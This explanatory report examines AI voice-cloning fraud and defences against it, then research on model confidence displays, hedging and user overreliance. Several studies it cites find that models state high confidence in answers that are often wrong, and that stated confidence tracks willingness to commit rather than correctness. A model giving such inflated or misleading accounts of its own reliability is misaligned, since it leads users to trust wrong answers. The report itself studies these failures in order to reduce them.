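Losses from corporate impersonation did not jump when cloning tools became cheap. The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for frauds in which criminals pose as an executive, supplier or lawyer, or take over their email account, to obtain a payment. Reported losses from these frauds were $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. This is some evidence that AI had not greatly increased losses by the end of 2024. However, companies and banks were improving their defences over the same period, so losses might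 have fallen without AI. The frauds at Fideuram and many of those alleged in New York happened after the period these figures cover.

Much of the work in the New York case would not have needed AI either. An employee who has never spoken to a particular British lawyer cannot compare the caller's voice with the real one, so an actor with a handwritten script could be enough. The fraudsters must also move the money before the banks can stop it, and a better voice clone does not help with that. Prosecutors allege that the group used accounts in nine countries. In a Florida email fraud case sentenced in April 2026, one defendant got four years in prison for setting up shell companies and accounts and laundering the proceeds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

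AI probably helps fraudsters most when the victim knows the person being imitated. Molesini had already noticed an unfamiliar number, and a stranger's voice might have increased his doubts. Before voice cloning, fraudsters had to find a mimic or choose a victim who did not know the voice. Now they can copy the voice of anyone whose interviews or speeches are online, which includes most chief executives and politicians.

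Generated content also greatly reduces the cost of each attempt at fraud. Suppose a tailored approach takes a person an hour, which costs the fraudsters $30, and one approach in 1,000 brings in $20,000. Each approach earns an average of $20, so they lose an average of $10 and would do better to pursue richer targets. If software cuts the cost to $1, the same approach makes an average profit of $19, even though it is no more persuasive. Fraud can therefore increase even if potential victims are as careful as ever, because criminals can profit from calling people who were once not worth their time, like the resident in Osceola County.

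## What stops a convincing impersonation?

The most dependable way to stop an impersonation is a call-back, which means confirming the request with the supposed sender through a channel already known to be theirs. It works however good the imitation is, because it does not depend on how the caller sounds. Technical defences test the voice, the file or the telephone number, but a request can still be fraudulent when these tests give correct results.

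| Defence | What it checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Whether the supposed sender made the request | The person who answers may be mistaken too |
| Second approver | Whether another person accepts the request | The second person may rely on the first |
| Payment delay | Nothing by itself | Someone has to use the time to check |
| Agreed phrase | Whether the caller knows a secret | People forget it, reveal it or do not ask for it |
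| Provenance data | Who signed a file, and whether it has changed since | Anyone can remove it |
| Watermark | Whether a participating company's tool made a file | Other tools add no such mark |
| Caller authentication | Whether the caller may use the number shown | Fraudsters can use numbers of their own |
| Deepfake detector | Whether audio or video resembles generated material | Errors on new tools and poor recordings |

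### Checking the request

Suppose an employee gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like the finance chief and wants $2 million sent abroad. The employee hangs up and dials the finance chief's number from the company directory. If the call was fake, the real finance chief answers and knows nothing about the request. A better voice clone would not have helped the fraudster, because the fraudster does not control the finance chief's phone. To beat the check, the fraudster would have to take over that number, for example by persuading the phone company to move it to a new SIM card, or get a false number into the directory beforehand.

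The phone number for a call-back has to come from a source older than the request. An employee who rings the number in the email's signature, or returns a missed call, will reach the fraudster. The company's own records may also be wrong if someone updated a supplier's number in response to a fraudulent email, so a change of contact details needs its own call-back.

A call-back also fails if it reaches someone who is honestly mistaken, as Fideuram's chairman was. The employee should ask who made the original request, call that person too, and keep going until someone confirms that they started it.

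A call-back costs little compared with the loss it can prevent on a large payment. If it costs $10 in staff time and would prevent a $2 million loss, it is worth making whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 200,000.

Requiring two people to approve a payment helps if the second person checks the request independently, but it adds almost no protection if they only ask the first person whether the payment is genuine. The requirement also forces a fraudster who has demanded secrecy to deceive someone else.

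A delay on unusual payments likewise helps only if someone uses the time to check them. At Fideuram, the warning came from a Portuguese bank that noticed the transfers, which it could not have done if Fideuram had held the payments without calling anyone. Since October 2025, EU law has also required payment firms in the euro area to check whether a payee's name matches the account number. The check catches a real supplier's name on a criminal's account, but not a request to pay a company that the criminals control.

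Families and small offices can agree on a phrase that a caller must give before anyone sends money. The phrase helps because a voice clone copies how someone speaks but not what they know. Hanging up and calling back is safer, because the phrase stops being secret once someone says it to a fraudster, and a caller who claims to be hurt or under arrest has an excuse for forgetting it.

A rule requiring a check on every payment above a set amount, however genuine the request seems, protects a company better than relying on employees to spot warning signs. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises employees to treat urgency and secrecy as warning signs, but real acquisitions have both, and an employee who is fully convinced will feel no need to check. It is hard to measure how much such rules reduce losses, partly because companies rarely announce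 a fraud that failed.

### Signed records of a file's origin

Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard is C2PA, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the standard records facts such as which tool made the file. It also adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that the contents have not changed since.

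A valid signature does not show that the content is true. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, trust rests on the identity of the signer. A finance ministry's signature on a video is good evidence that the ministry published it. But *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that if an attacker feeds a fake video stream into a device, software on the device will sign it like any other video.

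The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot does not preserve it, and some social media sites remove it during upload, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). Playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again creates a new file without the record. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a checker would have to treat a missing record as suspicious to deter people from removing it. That makes sense only if nearly all genuine files carry one. An ordinary telephone call can't carry a record because there is no file to attach it to.

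Even when the data survives, a platform has to read it and display a label. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a journalist posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%).

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed because those platforms did not read the metadata field Meta uses. A fraudster could also avoid an AI label by stripping the metadata before posting.

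### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the image or sound itself, too faint for people to notice but detectable by software designed to find it. It can survive some changes that remove attached data. Google puts one called SynthID in the output of its AI tools, and OpenAI adopted it in 2026. Meta has its own, called Content Seal.

A watermark is fairly good evidence that a participating company's tool made or altered the file, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the file is genuine. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's checking tool does not detect content from other companies' models. Fraudsters can also choose a voice-cloning program that adds no watermark.

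Ordinary changes to an image can also hide the mark. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. *Media Integrity and Authentication* notes that people can also add a watermark to media where it does not belong. An official could then point to the mark to dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

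Independent measurements of accuracy are scarce. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports that Google itself tested a partner's version of SynthID, with the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1%. It also reports finding no evaluation of the version OpenAI uses.

### Checking the number and the voice

Caller authentication checks the telephone number. In the United States, a system called STIR/SHAKEN lets the caller's phone company attach a digital signature indicating how well it knows the caller and the caller's right to use the number. The receiving company then verifies the signature. This makes it harder to fake the number of a bank or a sheriff's office, though older network equipment can drop the signature.

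The signature does not identify the person speaking. A fraudster can pass the check by calling from a properly registered number, or avoid it by using a messaging app. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers over the call's audio.

Some organisations use software to compare a caller's voice with a stored sample. This is a poor defence against a cloned voice, which is made to match the real speaker's. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a study of forensic voice examiners, points out that a comparison may strongly support a same-speaker conclusion even when the voice is synthetic. Someone has to check separately whether a human produced it.

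### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

A deepfake detector is usually a model trained on many real and generated recordings. It scores each new recording and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings.

The best detectors now do very well on clean recordings. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, tests them on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real, and keeps the answers secret. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) reports that the two best of 28 systems in October each made only three errors. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh work for Neural Defend, which made both systems and ran them itself before sending Podonos the results.

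Other products did much worse. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes, and Reality Defender flagged 53.7% of the real voices as fake. Nine of the 11 systems that anyone can download were between 48% and 63% accurate, when guessing would give 50%. An earlier release of Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* advised buyers to consider which kind of error would harm them most.

This test is easier for detectors than a fraudulent call would be. The real voices come from well-known public collections of people reading aloud, which may have been in some detectors' training data. Podonos has also made versions of the clips that imitate telephone sound, but Selvarajan and colleagues report that it had not published any results for them.

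Loudspeakers and telephone lines can hide the traces that detectors look for. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played fake speech through various loudspeakers and re-recorded it. The equal error rate of the best detector they tested rose from 4.7% to 18.2%. This is the error rate when the detector's threshold is set so that the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of real recordings it wrongly flags.

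A larger test, *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), included compression, background noise and echo in its 102,726 clips of English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese speech. The best team had an equal error rate of 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for an older open detector that the organisers ran. The team that won the practice round with 1.27% had 5.67% in the final round, which suggests that a good result on one set of recordings may not carry over to another.

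*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, reports the test closest to a real fraud. Eighty people role-played genuine and fraudulent calls to call-centre agents, using ten tools to generate the fake voices. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the researchers' chosen detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. It had been trained partly on fake speech sent through telephone calls, and detectors without such training did considerably worse.

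These rates are still better than people achieve by ear. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), listeners correctly identified 71.2% of fake recordings but only 64.1% of genuine ones. At that rate, they would doubt more than a third of genuine callers.

Video detectors also do worse outside the laboratory. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, report that detectors with 99% accuracy on a standard collection fell to 68.2% on real-world deepfakes. Many standard collections contain deepfakes made with old methods, and videos on social media often have subtitles, stickers or filters over the face. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy in an earlier test on deepfakes shared in 2024.

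### What an alarm means

Suppose 1 in 10,000 calls to a bank uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 95% of clones but wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. In a million calls, it catches 95 of the 100 clones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1 in 106.

Now suppose the bank gets 10,000 requests for unusually large payments, including those from all 100 clones, and uses the detector only on those 10,000.

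| | Every call | Large payment requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Calls screened | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Clones caught | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 49% |

Screening every call could still be worthwhile if an alarm only leads to another check. At five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 840 hours, or nearly nine hours for each clone caught. That time may cost less than the fraud. Blocking everyone the detector flags would be a mistake, because 99% of them are genuine customers. Staff may also start to ignore the alarms if nearly all of them are false.

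An alarm is a strong reason to stop a large payment, but the bank should call back on every large request, even when there is no alarm. The detector misses 5 clones, so about 1 in 2,000 of the requests it does not flag is still a fraud. On a $5 million payment, that is an expected loss of about $2,500, far more than a call-back costs. At the 76.3% detection rate in Microsoft's loudspeaker test, 24 clones would get through instead of 5. Once the bank calls back on every large request, the detector is useful mainly for the many smaller requests that staff have no time to check.

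### What the law requires

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls, so callers generally need consent to use one in a call to a mobile or home phone. The ruling followed a robocall that cloned President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in a primary. The consultant behind that call received a $6 million fine, but under a separate law against falsifying caller ID. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, trial courts have been free to reject the Commission's reading of the robocall law.

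A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in April 2024 bans posing as a business, a government body or an officer of either, with or without AI. It lets the Commission seek refunds and civil penalties in court. Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation still nearly doubled in 2025. They might have risen further without the rule, but penalties are unlikely to deter fraudsters who expect to stay anonymous or out of reach abroad. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports that Texas laws and a new task force at the US Justice Department also address voice-cloning fraud.

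The EU's AI Act requires people and companies that use AI systems to disclose deepfakes, and requires providers of those systems to add machine-readable marks to their output. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) says these duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the marking duty.

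A fraudster will not announce that a voice is fake, so the duty to disclose mainly affects honest users. The marking duty could do more to stop fraud, because a tool can add the mark whatever its user intends. But the mark only helps if someone checks for it, and criminals can use tools whose makers ignore the law.

A California law that also took effect on August 2 requires large providers to offer a public tool for detecting their own output. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that month for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the available detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

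Rules on who bears the loss may have more effect, because they give banks a financial reason to stop fraudulent payments. US federal law generally requires banks to refund electronic transfers that a consumer did not authorise, but not payments that a fraudster tricked the consumer into sending. UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of such tricks since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank also has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to move stolen money. UK banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours while they investigate.

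The British scheme covers only individuals, very small businesses and charities, and only payments within the country, so it would not have helped most of the companies in the New York case. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would make payment firms refund customers deceived by someone posing as the firm. Those rules would not cover customers deceived by someone posing as a chief executive.

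British banks returned most of the money lost to eligible frauds in the first months of the refund scheme, according to the UK's payments regulator. This shows that the scheme moved losses from customers to banks, but not that it reduced fraud. Some banks had warned that guaranteed refunds would make customers less careful, and the rules let a bank refuse to refund most customers who were grossly negligent.

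## Does showing a model's confidence help people judge its answers?

Showing a model's confidence can help people judge its answers, but most displays researchers have tested did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The clearest improvements came from first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", and from numerical scores that people learned to read through immediate feedback. Other displays only increased or decreased how much people relied on the model. A display can help only if the model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, and users notice the difference and act on it.

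### How to estimate a model's confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, but less well for written answers, because the probability can be split among several ways of phrasing the same fact. Researchers can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability it assigns to "true".

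Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it takes several times as much computation, and a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. Researchers who can see a model's internal calculations also search them for patterns that predict whether an answer is right.

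Users of a commercial chatbot can often gauge its confidence only by asking how sure it is. A reply such as "90% sure" is generated text too, and it may not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

### Calibration is not enough

Suppose a model marks 100 answers "90% sure" and 70 are right. Its confidence is 20 points too high. To find the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, measure this gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the same model marks another 100 answers "60% sure" and 60 are right, that group has no gap, and the expected calibration error for all 200 answers is 10 points.

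A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding mistakes. If a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and marks all 100 "70% sure", its calibration is perfect, but the scores don't show which 30 answers are wrong. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

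Developers can often correct poor calibration afterwards, but poor discrimination is harder to fix. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in an image-based task. The model's probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right. Rescaling the probabilities removed the overconfidence by lowering their average to 53%, but it barely changed how well they separated right placements from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.62 after). *Know When You're Wrong* found several open models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but was poorly calibrated.

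*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that measures like calibration error also miss many failures in agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help.

### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Recent models have some ability to tell when they are likely to be wrong, but their stated confidence doesn't always show it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models how confident they were in their answers to research questions. When the evidence was buried in other material, GPT-5.6-sol gave at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98%, but only 81% of them were right. They included 22 of its 26 wrong answers, so a user who checked only the less confident answers would have caught just 4. Claude Fable 5's confidence varied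 more from answer to answer, and it was only mildly overconfident.

Some models state less confidence than their accuracy justifies. Claude Opus 4.6 did so consistently in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private test, though it was still the best-calibrated model. Two models scored better than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

A model's confidence ratings are usually more informative when it gives them after working out its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ratings in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.50 (chance level) before it solved a problem and 0.79 afterwards. The gains for factual recall were modest. Forecasts made beforehand can still be somewhat informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate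 its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry, then attempt 87 of them. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.71.

How researchers obtain the estimate also matters. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared two methods in four models that answered without reasoning first. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for the probability of the chosen answer, and from 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' numerical confidence ratings. On one test, Gemma 4 gave a rating of 100 out of 100 more than 98% of the time.

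Each model then received its own answer again and chose between showing it to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and the same was true in four reasoning models. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. In two Gemma models, internal activity recorded just after an answer was also more closely related to the later choice than to the answer's accuracy. Reading a model's internal state is therefore not a sure way to tell whether its answer is true.

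### What people learn from the text alone

Most chatbots do not display confidence scores, so users have to judge from the wording of the answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others saw short trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o.

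With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities for the same answers. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model claimed to be and how much it wrote. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar effect in a different task. Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

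Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of more honest wording by selecting cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that informative wording helps, although the analysis only simulated a system that always chose its words this way.

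Judging the model more accurately did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions better, because most knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. Across those experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer may be wrong is more useful when people can look up the right one.

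### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hedges by giving 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and letting them use the web. One group had no AI help. The others saw AI answers based on real ones from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. The hedges were first-person in one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and impersonal in the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

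Participants who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. The AI was wrong half the time, and people without its help got 74.2% right, so first-person hedges recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by using it.

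The researchers also split participants' accuracy by whether the AI was right:

| What participants saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
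| Impersonal group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about which answers were wrong. First-person hedges probably worked by making people check more. Participants who saw them reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also did better than the group that saw no hedges on wrong answers that had no hedge, which suggests that seeing some hedges made them more careful in general.

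An impersonal hedge came closer to lowering reliance for right and wrong answers alike. It made people about 15 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, but also about 12 points less likely to accept a right one. With a more accurate model, that would do more harm than good. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, hedging 100 answers at random would have led them to reject about 10 or 11 more right answers and only 1 or 2 more wrong ones. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but they show why hedges need to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

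Small differences in wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share of people relying on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

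"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean nearly the same thing, but reliance differed by 32 points, so a developer who matches phrases to probabilities has to test how people interpret each one. The figures also suggest that a false "I am certain" does more harm than a wrong answer with no claim of confidence, because far fewer people relied on answers that began with "I would answer", which is close to a plain answer.

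### Scores, diagrams and coloured words

Numbers and graphics avoid the ambiguity of words, but people may still use them badly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three such displays using 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered correctly. The first was a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. The second was a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The third coloured individual words red when the model had given them a low probability.

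| Display | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram with scores | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Coloured words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy. Coloured words raised agreement with right and wrong answers by about the same amount, so they increased reliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones, possibly because an answer with only a few red words looks as if the rest has been checked. A word may also have a low probability because the phrasing is unusual, not because the fact is doubtful.

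Participants who saw the diagram checked answers less. They opened links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources, but participants' accuracy did not measurably improve. Both the diagram and the single score made participants less confident in their own answers.

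The scores may have been the problem. They came from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers chose not to select answers for which its uncertainty estimates were good. The results are a reasonable guide to what happens when a company adds a confidence display to an ordinary model, but they do not show how people would respond to a more informative score.

In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants each completed 50 rounds of a task. In each round, they saw an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common, with a highly informative confidence score, and judged whether the guess was right. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so only the score could help. Participants learned immediately whether each judgment was correct.

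Some participants saw confidence scores that were systematically too high, and they learned to discount them. At first they accepted 62% of the AI's wrong guesses, compared with 48% for people who saw more accurate scores. By the last ten rounds they accepted only 19%, and their overall accuracy had risen from 55% to 87%, about the same as in the group with more accurate scores. Even in a group where high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, though 44% of participants in that group did not learn the pattern.

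This experiment gives the strongest evidence that displaying confidence can improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but its conditions were unusually favourable. A person who used the scores perfectly could have been right 97% of the time, far more often than the language models' confidence allows. Users of language models also rarely get such feedback, so they have little chance to discover that answers marked "98% sure" are right 81% of the time.

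### The cost of admitting doubt

Even informative hedges can lose their effect if they appear too often. Suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 answers wrong, and hedges on 4 of those 5 and on 19 of the 95 right ones. A user who checks all 23 hedged answers will find that 19 are right and may reasonably stop checking, even though a hedged answer is about 13 times as likely to be wrong as one without a hedge. The hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues typically took about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether people start to ignore hedges after months of use.

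Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. In the same experiment, participants gave their first impression of how much they would want to use the system, on a 5-point scale. The average was 3.25 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges, the wording that protected people best. One participant called the hedging system "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce the rating, but they also did not significantly improve accuracy.

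Clarifying questions have the opposite effect. Asking what the user wants can make a model seem careful, but it isn't evidence that the answer will be right. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of its three answers then broke one of the task's requirements.

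People who had answered the assistant's clarifying questions were more satisfied and felt that it understood them better. They also spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept an error if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. A company that chose a design by user satisfaction alone would pick clarifying questions over first-person hedges, even though the questions increased overreliance and the hedges reduced it.

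Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

### Withholding the answer

Declining to answer is the strongest signal of doubt a model can give, because users cannot accept a wrong answer they never see and don't have to interpret a phrase or a percentage. But a model that declines will also withhold some right answers, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what users can do without the model.

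The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues allows a rough estimate of when withholding an answer helps people. On questions that the AI got wrong, people without AI help were about 32 percentage points more accurate than people who saw its unhedged answers. On questions that it got right, people without help were about 11 points less accurate. By these figures, withholding an answer helps when the chance that it is wrong is above about 25%, so abstaining can be worthwhile even when an answer is probably right. However, people might behave differently after a model says "I don't know" than they do with no model at all.

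The threshold for withholding an answer would be much higher for the multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and colleagues used. People without specialist knowledge get about 35% of similar questions right on their own, so if they would otherwise follow the model, withholding its answer helps them only when that answer has less than a 35% chance of being right.

Abstention also works only as well as the model's ability to spot its likely errors. In Kumaran's tests of the four models without reasoning, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but the difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points. Some models abstained on fewer than 10% of questions, and others on more than 70%. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is good at spotting its errors.

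Demir's test on court opinions measured the downside of abstaining more directly. Requiring a second model to agree with Gemini 3.8 Flash halved its wrong citations, avoiding 90 per 1,000 questions. But it also caused 97 more needless reviews, in which a person has to look at a question although the right answer was available. The extra reviews are worthwhile for a lawyer who could be fined for a wrong citation.

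Reducing wrong citations further requires much more human review. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. If a model returns a probability for each option, users can choose how high that probability must be before they accept an answer without review. Someone searching for background reading could set a low threshold and accept more errors, while a lawyer about to file an appeal could set a high one and check more answers.

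## Do sources, warnings and added effort make people check?

Links to sources help people reject some wrong answers, although most people never open them. A general warning that a model can make mistakes has little effect on what people do, but a warning about a particular weakness can lead them to check more. Designs that make people think before accepting an answer reduce overreliance, but people dislike these designs and may also reject more right answers when using them.

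### From doubt to a changed decision

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments in which people used AI advice that was sometimes wrong. They separate four outcomes that other researchers often treat as one: doubting an answer, checking it, finding the error, and changing a decision because of it. People can stop at any point. They may suspect a figure but be too busy to look it up, they may look it up but misread the source, or they may find the error but decide it does not matter.

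A warning can make people doubt more answers without making them check more. Suppose people doubt 40 of 100 wrong answers, check 20 of those, and find the error in 10. If a warning makes them doubt 60 but they still check only 20, they still find only 10 errors. People can also reject an answer without checking it, so overreliance can fall even if nobody checks anything.

All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Most therefore cannot show at which point a remedy worked or failed.

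People's own reports are poor evidence of whether they check. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying a model's output, but students reported less improvement in judging whether it was accurate. One student who had accepted a wrong answer about tax law concluded that judging such answers requires knowledge of the field.

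### What links and explanations do

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of links and explanations separately. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Its answers included a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but had to agree not to search the web themselves.

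The first two columns of figures below show participants' accuracy. The last two combine those figures, first for Theta at its actual accuracy and then for a model that was right 90% of the time, assuming people reacted to it as they did to Theta.

| What participants saw | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, Theta right 50% of the time | Overall, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
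| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and when participants saw both links and an explanation, they rejected only 23.1% of the wrong answers, about the same as when they saw the answer alone.

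With a model that was right more than about 57% of the time, people would answer more questions correctly with both links and explanations than with links alone, so the findings don't necessarily mean that a company should remove the explanations. Even with both, people would do worse than someone who accepted every answer from the model that was right 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the right answers often seemed implausible and participants rejected many of them.

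Explanations also seem to reduce doubt. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it had one. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked data that a model had extracted from documents. Model-written explanations let them decide quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

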